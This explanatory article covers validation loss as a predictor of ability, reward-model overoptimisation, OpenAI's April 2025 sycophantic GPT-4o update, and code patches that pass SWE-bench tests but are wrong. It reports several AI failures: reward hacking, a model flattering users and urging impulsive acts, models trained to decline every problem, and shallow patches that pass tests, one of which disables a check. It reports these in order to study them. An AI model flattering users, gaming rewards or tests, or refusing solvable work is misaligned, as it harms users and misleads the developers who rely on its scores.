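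These examples show that lower loss does not always bring higher accuracy. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to test many models on many tasks. Developers care because they would like to train a few small models, fit a curve from loss to task score, and use it to predict how a large, expensive model will perform. In the favourable case, task performance is roughly linear in a simple transformation of the validation loss.

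In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups: tasks where performance got worse as loss fell, rose and then dropped, was too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

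The count measures how many tasks a team could have predicted with a simple curve, and it comes from one set of models. It doesn't mean that 61% of tasks got worse. A task with a sudden late rise still improves as loss falls, but small models can't be used to forecast that improvement.

The choice of validation text also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. At a given validation loss, the RedPajama models did better when that loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. The models and their answers were identical in both comparisons, so a team comparing training collections by loss can get either result depending on which text it uses for validation.

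A trend also doesn't necessarily carry over from one laboratory's setup to another's. Two earlier projects had ten tasks in common, and the researchers found visibly different trends on three of them. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, for instance, rose and fell with loss in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer options. On a yes/no reading test called BoolQ, one project showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A real relationship between loss and accuracy can easily be invisible among models that are all about equally good.

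### Lower loss before fine-tuning, worse results after it

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on particular tasks or on examples of good answers. A model with a lower pretraining loss can perform worse after fine-tuning than one with a higher loss.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* changed one training setting and held the data and the model design fixed. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, and 0.1 is the usual strength. These are the results for an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters:

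| Weight decay | Validation loss after pretraining | Reasoning performance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | highest |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | better than at 0.1 |

The loss difference between the top and bottom rows means that the model with the strongest weight decay gave the correct token about 9% less probability, on a geometric average. It still learned six reasoning tasks better than the model with the lowest loss, so choosing a checkpoint by validation loss would have selected the worst of the three.

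This model was *overtrained*, which means it was trained on much more text than is needed to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. A common rule puts that amount at about 20 tokens per parameter, and this model was trained on 140. The term doesn't imply overfitting. Developers often overtrain on purpose, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites five works in which a better next-token predictor didn't reliably lead to a better model after further training, including a 2025 study of overtrained models by Springer and colleagues.

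The weight-decay results suggest that overtraining makes the problem worse but isn't necessary for it. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller models also did best after fine-tuning if they had first been trained with stronger weight decay than the value that minimised loss. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, a weight decay of 1.0 was best for both. The paper suggests that weight decay makes a model's internal representations easier to build on. Simple classifiers could identify the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from models trained with more of it. The paper also notes that for very large models trained for very long, a markedly lower loss may matter more than easier fine-tuning.

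Training for longer can have a similar effect. In the brain-recording experiments of *LaBraM at Scale*, scores after fine-tuning fell by about two percentage points while the loss kept falling. Part of that drop could be chance, because the researchers chose the earlier checkpoint for having the highest fine-tuned score. But scores also fell under a *linear probe*, a test in which researchers freeze the model and train only a simple classifier on its internal features. For one of the smallest models, the loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949 between the 9th and 49th pass over the data, while the linear-probe score fell from 52.98% to 51.71%.

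*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) tested a model that reads molecules as strings of symbols. It compared 17 checkpoints, saved over four passes through 42.4 billion tokens, on 36 tasks such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV. On 26 of the tasks, lower validation loss tended to go with worse linear-probe results. Fine-tuning results stopped improving early, and performance peaked before the model had read all the data once.

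Sagawa and Kojima also measured the loss on the molecules in the test tasks, and it fell too. The model kept getting better at filling in missing symbols in these molecules while its features became less useful for predicting what the molecules do. Unfamiliar inputs therefore can't explain why the features got worse, though changes in what users send are a separate cause of failures.

The effect depended on how the researchers reduced the loss. When they used larger models instead of longer training, lower loss mostly went with better results. The longer-training test also used a tiny model, with under 5 million parameters. And because 24 of the 36 tasks concern related quantum-chemical properties, 26 out of 36 is weaker evidence than it would be if the tasks were unrelated.

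### Why models with equal loss often have equal abilities

There is also considerable evidence that loss tracks ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, review work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that pretraining loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. According to the review, this held when researchers changed the model's size, training settings, architecture, or even the way it splits text into tokens, so two models that reach the same loss by different routes end up with the same abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this the perplexity–capability correspondence and assumes it without testing it again.

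Much of the evidence above is compatible with the correspondence between equal loss and equal ability, which doesn't imply that a lower loss improves performance on every task. All ten Pythia runs dipped in performance on the same kind of sentence early in training, as expected if models at a similar stage have similar weaknesses. Changing the validation text reversed the ranking of C4 and RedPajama models, but those models had learned from different data, so they didn't meet the condition for the correspondence.

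The weight-decay experiments are harder to explain this way, because they held the data fixed and changed only a training setting. However, they measured performance after fine-tuning. Perhaps models with equal loss can do the same things right after pretraining but differ in how well they learn during fine-tuning.

Ni and colleagues' repeated-text run looks like an exception. Its validation loss fell and then rose, so the model passed through the same loss values twice, and its accuracy was higher the second time. The correspondence between loss and accuracy that holds in ordinary training may well fail after dozens of passes over the same text.

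*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) reports a smaller discrepancy between training loss and benchmark scores. Chen and Wei trained two conventional models with 3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens each, one with 128 wide layers and one with 512 narrow layers. The 128-layer model had the lower training loss, but the models' average benchmark scores were nearly identical, and the 512-layer model did better on school mathematics problems and on MMLU. This is weak evidence at most, because they trained each design only once.

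Poor tuning could also account for some of the irregular results. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues tried to predict the loss of larger models from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no usable pattern when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but one emerged with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings, with only 7.9% of combinations coming close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Researchers who compare badly tuned small models may therefore see noise where a regular relationship exists, and Lourie and colleagues argue that benchmark predictions inherit this problem. However, they didn't retune the models behind the 46-task analysis, so nobody knows how many of the 28 irregular tasks would become regular.

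Together, the studies support using loss to compare designs or settings when the training data is the same, the models are well tuned and the text isn't heavily repeated. They give much less support for using it to choose between training datasets or to decide which checkpoint to fine-tune.

### Coverage: whether the right answer is within reach

Average loss can be an unreliable guide to what a model can become, so Chen and colleagues propose measuring *coverage* instead. Their theory starts from best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N answers to the same prompt and a checker, such as a program that compares each answer with a known solution, returns the best one. They focus on the case where the checker is right (a poor one can give rising scores to worse answers). The formula for the probability of at least one failure in repeated runs, 1 − (1 − p)^N, also gives the probability of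 at least one success when p is the chance of a correct answer on each attempt.

With 50 attempts, success is almost certain whether p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1 or 0.9, but it is unlikely if p is 0.0005. Loss falls whether p rises from 0.0005 to 0.1 or from 0.1 to 0.9, so it can fall with almost no gain in best-of-N performance.

The formal definition compares the model with a reference source of answers, which in pretraining is the process that produced the training text:

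```
Cov_N = Pr( reference probability of y / model probability of y ≥ N )
```

Here y is a whole answer drawn from the reference source. An answer counts as missed if the model gives it at most 1/N of the probability that the reference does. Despite the name, a *low* value is good, because it means the model misses few answers.

Two invented models show the difference. To keep things simple, each prompt has one right answer, which the reference source always gives.

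| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.1 on every prompt | 0.9 on 80% of prompts, 0.0005 on the rest |
| Mean loss per answer | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Success with 1 attempt | 10% | 72% |
| Success with 50 attempts | 99.5% | 80.5% |
| Cov_50 (share of answers missed) | 0% | 20% |

Model D has lower loss and does much better than model C with a single attempt, but model C does much better with 50 attempts. Coverage at N = 50 predicts model C's advantage, but loss does not.

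In statistical terms, loss depends on the average of the logarithm of that probability ratio, whereas coverage measures how often the ratio is extreme. A low average does limit the number of extreme cases. Chen and colleagues prove that

```
Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)
```

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how far the model's loss on whole answers exceeds the lowest possible loss. But the limit is loose. For the two invented models it allows 79% of answers to be missed by model C and 55% by model D, which puts them in the wrong order.

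The limit also becomes useless for long answers, because KL adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens. According to the same theory, keeping failures down to 10% could then take around e^(10/0.1), or e^100, attempts. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, KL grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage at the end of training was about the same at all three lengths tested, and best-of-N worked.

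Chen and colleagues explain the difference by showing that a model can achieve good coverage from less data than it needs for a low loss. Their simplest case is a rare event. If it happens once in 1,000 examples, there is a 61% chance that it never appears in a sample of 500. A model that copies the observed frequencies will then give it a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss infinite. But the model misses only one answer in 1,000, so its coverage is excellent.

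In the graph experiment, KL fell steadily throughout training, while coverage improved and then, in some cases, got worse. The two measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N, where the checkpoint with the lowest KL wasn't the one that succeeded most often.

Teams can't compute coverage directly unless their model is learning from another model whose probabilities are available, because nobody knows the true probability of each piece of ordinary training text. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend choosing among checkpoints by a tournament instead of by validation loss. For each pair of checkpoints, a team counts the held-out answers to which one gives at least N times as much probability as the other. The team then prefers a checkpoint that no rival often beats by this margin. In the graph experiment, the tournament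 picked better checkpoints for best-of-N than the lowest KL did.

The theory assumes that the training text contains good answers to the task reasonably often, and that some setting of the model's weights could reproduce the text's true probabilities. The experiment uses a single artificial task. Coverage may still be useful beyond best-of-N. Earlier studies found that success with many attempts is a good indicator of how well a model will do after reinforcement learning, which makes correct answers more likely only if the model already produces some. But most users get one answer and have no perfect checker, so model D would serve them far better than model C. A team that selects a checkpoint for its coverage therefore still has to measure how often the finished system fails on the first attempt.

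## How optimising a reward signal separates it from what users need

Best-of-N sampling works when a checker can recognise a right answer. Most requests have no such checker, so developers train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. It learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

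```
Pr(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(score 2 − score 1))
```

If answer 1 scores one point higher, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being the preferred one. Developers then use the scores to pick the best of N answers or as the reward in reinforcement learning. (For code, unit tests can do the scoring.)

A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can become unreliable once training searches for answers that score high. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." If the score keeps rising while true quality falls, researchers call this *reward overoptimisation*.

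### Lucky errors and systematic flaws

Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A system draws 100 answers and keeps the top scorer. On average its score will be about 3.5 points above the mean, but only half of that gain is real. The other half is luck, because an answer is more likely to come top if the reward model happens to overrate it. In general:

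```
expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))
```

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The effect is called *regressional* Goodhart. It makes the top score overstate the answer's quality, but it doesn't make selecting from more answers harmful. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the top score rises to about 5.4 and that answer's true quality to about 2.7.

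*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the formula for normally distributed quality and for errors that are either normally distributed or small. Under those conditions, true quality must keep rising with the score. In the paper's experiments, true quality eventually fell as the score rose, so lucky errors of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

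Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall in answer quality is *extremal* Goodhart, where optimisation pushes answers outside the range the reward model learned from. Suppose the answers in the comparison data run from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones are usually better because they contain more information. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Reinforcement learning then produces 2,000-word answers that score very well but that users don't want to read. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

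If one answer's reward is too high by chance, a second, independent score would probably expose the error. But when a systematic flaw in the reward affects every answer of a certain kind, the model can learn during training to produce that kind every time.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

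To measure how far optimisation had moved a model, they used the KL divergence from the starting model and took its square root:

```
KL = average of ln( optimised model's probability of an answer / starting model's probability of it )
d  = √KL
```

The average is over answers that the optimised model writes. If d is zero, the model hasn't changed. The gold reward R then followed a different curve for each method:

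```
best-of-N:               R = d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning:  R = d × (a − b × ln d)
```

R is the gain over the starting model, whose average reward is set at zero. The constant a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how strong the later decline is. Both come from fitting the curve to data, and they depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the number of comparisons it was trained on. Gao and colleagues interpret a as reflecting lucky errors and b as mostly reflecting systematic flaws.

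With a = 1 and b = 0.1, best-of-N gives the following values. Those in the proxy column hold if the proxy score rises in step with d, as it roughly did in the experiments.

| d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, so users would be no better off than with the starting model. The proxy score has doubled since the peak, so a team that sees only the proxy column has no reason to stop optimising.

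These values of a and b are only for illustration. For best-of-N, KL equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, or d ≈ 3.2. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that value of d. The fitted values of a and b differ between the two methods, so values from one shouldn't be used for the other. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

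Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more, though the experiments covered only two sizes.

The largest limitation is that the gold reward was itself a model's output. Experiments of this design measure the gap between a proxy and its labels, so they cannot detect cases where people label an answer as good only because it looks good. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate their reward model deliberately.

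### How well the curves have held up

The general pattern has appeared in many other settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but that a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. So there is good evidence that true reward rises and then falls, but much less for any exact formula.

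Khalaf and colleagues offer a proof that, for best-of-N and similar methods, true reward either moves in one direction or has one turning point. Their theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too general. If average quality rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases, the true reward under best-of-N can do the same. The result holds when quality has only one turning point along the proxy score, as in the length example.

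In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the question is how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. The theoretical answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

```
√( min( ln M, K ) )
```

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the team allows. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify an increase of only about 2.3 in K. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million would raise the achievable gain by about 41%.

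Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law about data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and plain ln M explained 99.0%, a negligible difference. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Both logarithmic curves fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, so the diminishing returns are much more certain than the square root of ln M. The experiments only selected or reweighted stored answers, and no one has yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a language model.

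### Stopping early, adding judges and refreshing the reward model

To stop at the peak, a team needs more than the proxy score, which doesn't show where the peak is. HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best N for best-of-N from a set of answers that have both proxy and true scores, so the team still needs some trustworthy labels.

Many teams instead reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with KL. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't give a better true reward at any given KL, though they suspect this result depends on the training settings.

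A KL limit that is safe for one system may also be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examined a method that rewards varied output instead of penalising distance from the starting model. Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised at similar KL values.

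Another remedy is to average several reward models, so that an answer can't win by fooling just one. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If J reward models each have error variance σ², and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

```
variance of the averaged error = σ² × ( 1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J )
```

If reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.6σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505σ². Averaging just two models with independent errors would reduce it to 0.5σ². Reward models trained on similar data tend to share errors, so adding more of them can reduce the variance very little.

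Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would if long answers really were better. A team needs outside evidence to tell the difference. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because when it disagrees with the others, its own error looks the same as an error they share. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two references that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

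They also show that the expected overstatement from picking the best of N answers is at most √(2v ln N), apart from any constant offset, where v limits the spread of the averaged error. Going from 10 answers to 10,000 only doubles this limit. But the limit assumes that the judges stay equally accurate on whatever answers the search reaches, and this assumption fails when training leads to unfamiliar kinds of answers.

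That suggests collecting new comparisons as the model changes and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what to expect if a team splits the distance d into k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each:

```
R = k × (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)) = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)
```

The extra term, b × d × ln k, grows by less with each round. Refreshing the reward model also leaves the value of a unchanged, so it does not reduce lucky errors.

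*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, using a larger gold reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every setup tested.

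The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the language model from its original state each time. The formula instead assumes that each round continues from the previous one. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous model, it never recovered from overoptimising in the second round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little at 70 million parameters and clearly more at 160 million. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to large ones.

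### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

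OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and users who tried the model in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations required for release measured it.

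The testers' impressions gave OpenAI a reason to hold back the update, but the numbers were favourable and it chose to launch, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

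The A/B tests were a weaker check than they appeared. They measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings. If people tend to reward agreement in the moment, a more agreeable model would score higher in both training and the tests. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but would not have removed this bias.

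OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company did and what its tests showed, but it is much more tentative about why the model became sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes "may have played a part" in combination. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more definitely that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

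The explanation is at least arithmetically plausible. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.2 higher. The candid answer's total score is still 0.1 higher if either new signal is added alone, but 0.1 lower if both are added. Testing the two changes separately would therefore not have revealed the problem.

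After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, let volunteers try some updates before release, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

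### When one part of a reward hides a decline in another

A combined reward can rise even though one of its parts is getting worse. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, report an example from mathematics. As a point of comparison for their own method, they trained a model with 4 billion parameters by an existing method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

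```
reward = correct − (correct − q)²
```

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of the squared term is the *Brier score*, a measure of how well confidence matches results, and lower is better. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy peaked at around step 400 and then declined. Its Brier score generally kept improving.

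Invented numbers show how the reward allows this:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 35% |
| Confidence stated on every answer | 80% | 35% |
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Average reward | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The later model gets more answers wrong but receives a higher total reward because it has stopped overstating its confidence. The reward lets this gain in calibration outweigh the loss of accuracy. It doesn't encourage mistakes, because any single answer still scores at least as high if it is right as if it is wrong.

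Choosing a checkpoint by its reward can then preserve the decline in the final model. Arora and colleagues picked the RLCR checkpoint with the highest average reward on a separate set of problems, which was step 800, well past the peak in AIME accuracy. They show the decline for one model on one benchmark, so it may not be typical. Their own method generally kept improving on AIME with the same training problems and matching settings, which makes it less likely that the model had already learned all it could from the data.

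Whether users are worse off depends on how the product uses the model's confidence. If it shows every answer and hides the confidence, users see more mistakes. If it withholds answers below 50% confidence, users see no answers from the later model in the table, right or wrong.

Rewarding a model for declining a problem it can't solve carries a similar risk. In a maze task, Arora and colleagues gave 1 point for reaching the goal, 0.4 for retreating to a safe square and 0 for an error. A program that reaches the goal one time in five and otherwise fails earns 0.2 on average, while one that always retreats earns 0.4. Programs trained with two standard reinforcement-learning methods quickly learned to retreat every time. A language model trained on mathematics with the same rewards ended up declining every training problem.

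Arora and colleagues' alternative raises a weighted sum of two logarithms:

```
(1 − c) × ln Pr(success) + c × ln(1 − Pr(error))
```

The team chooses c according to how much caution it wants. The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a model can't do well by declining every question. Compared with the least cautious setting on AIME, the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model did this by declining at least 73% of the time, so a team that counts refusals as failures would see a slightly higher failure rate.

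## How code can pass its tests and still fail in use

Developers who train a model to write code don't need a reward model to score every answer, because they can run the code. A *test* is a short program that runs part of a piece of software on a chosen input and checks the result. A training system can run a whole collection of tests, called a test suite, on whatever the model writes, and give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. Benchmarks use the same rule, so the test pass rate can be both the number that training raises and the score that developers publish. Once the code goes live, its production failures are bugs in the ordinary sense, such as crashes and wrong results. (Bugs in the software that serves a model are a different matter.)

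The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench. Each task comes from an *issue*, a report of a bug or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The tests come from the *pull request*, or PR, the proposed code change that a person used to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets the issue and the old code but not the tests, and that its code change, or patch, counts as correct only if it passes two sets of tests. Tests in one set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while tests in the other pass on the old code and should keep passing.

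SWE-bench Verified, a later version of SWE-bench, has 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 1,699 that engineers had screened. SWE-bench Pro, also a later version, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages and requires larger code changes.

### What a passing test leaves unchecked

One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The patch must give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tries only the password "secret". *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that passed this test but didn't convert the password to text, so they fail if the password is stored as a number.

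Engineers often measure *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage would not have revealed this problem, because the test did run the faulty line. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test can run a changed line without checking the behaviour the change affects.

Code can also have problems that most tests don't check for. For example, a function that lists a customer's invoices might pass all its tests on a database of 20 invoices but be too slow to use on the live one, which holds 20 million. It might also paste whatever the customer types straight into a database query, which lets an attacker read other people's invoices. It might write dates with the day first when the accounting system reads them with the month first. And it might duplicate 40 lines from another file, so an engineer who later corrects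 a tax rule in one place will probably miss the other. A team can test for load, security and integration with other systems, but that takes more work than checking one function at a time. Duplicated code is harder to test for because it does no damage until somebody changes one copy.

If training rewards passing tests, these gaps can grow. Here is an invented model before and after training, assuming that the tests accept every correct patch:

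| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches, which all pass | 50% | 55% |
| Wrong patches that pass | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong patches that fail the tests | 40% | 20% |
| Pass rate | 60% | 80% |
| Share of passing patches that are wrong | 17% | 31% |

The pass rate has risen by 20 points, and the model solves slightly more tasks. But if a team ships every patch that passes, almost a third of those patches will be wrong, up from a sixth.

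Older repair programs, which searched through many possible patches until one passed the tests, had a similar problem. Wu and colleagues describe Long and Rinard's analysis of two such programs, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the programs stopped at an early passing patch, they found fewer correct repairs if they searched a larger set of candidates. Those ratios apply only to the programs studied, but a team that samples many patches from a language model and keeps one that passes runs the same kind of risk.

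### Running accepted patches through stricter tests

Researchers estimate how many passing patches are wrong by testing them more thoroughly. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports the results of running all the projects' available tests on patches from three coding agents. Of the patches that had counted as correct, 7.8% failed.

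They then had a language model write tests on which an agent's patch and the human fix would behave differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. Altogether, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

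SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates for points that had none. One incorrect patch removed the error by switching off the check in the affected mode, so the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

Yu and colleagues applied stricter tests to 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from its top 30 agents. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines that no test had run. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that could pass the existing tests, and further tests to catch them. Of the agents' 11,041 patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the enlarged test suites. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

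New tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the added tests required details specific to the human fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the figure to about 15%, so the result doesn't depend on the corrections alone.

Of 100 sampled rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on test results encourages shallow fixes of this kind. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained with and without rewards based on test results.

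The number of wrong patches a study finds depends heavily on its tests. An earlier method called UTBoost rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. The estimates of 11% and 20% also come from different agents and procedures, so the higher figure doesn't show that agents have become worse. Because of these differences, Wu and colleagues decline to average such rates.

### What maintainers accept

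The *maintainers* of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the main version of the code, and they look at more than test results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' standards on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

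METR staff reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task across the whole set of tasks, so the agent's work could still save time.

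In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The pull requests covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%:

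```
adjusted acceptance = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted
                    = 34% / 68% = 50%   (METR's example)
```

Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

That is good evidence that test scores overstate how much of an agent's work a project could use unchanged, but weaker evidence about bugs. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code, but rejected others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which users might never notice. The agents also had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR says better instructions might resolve many of the problems.

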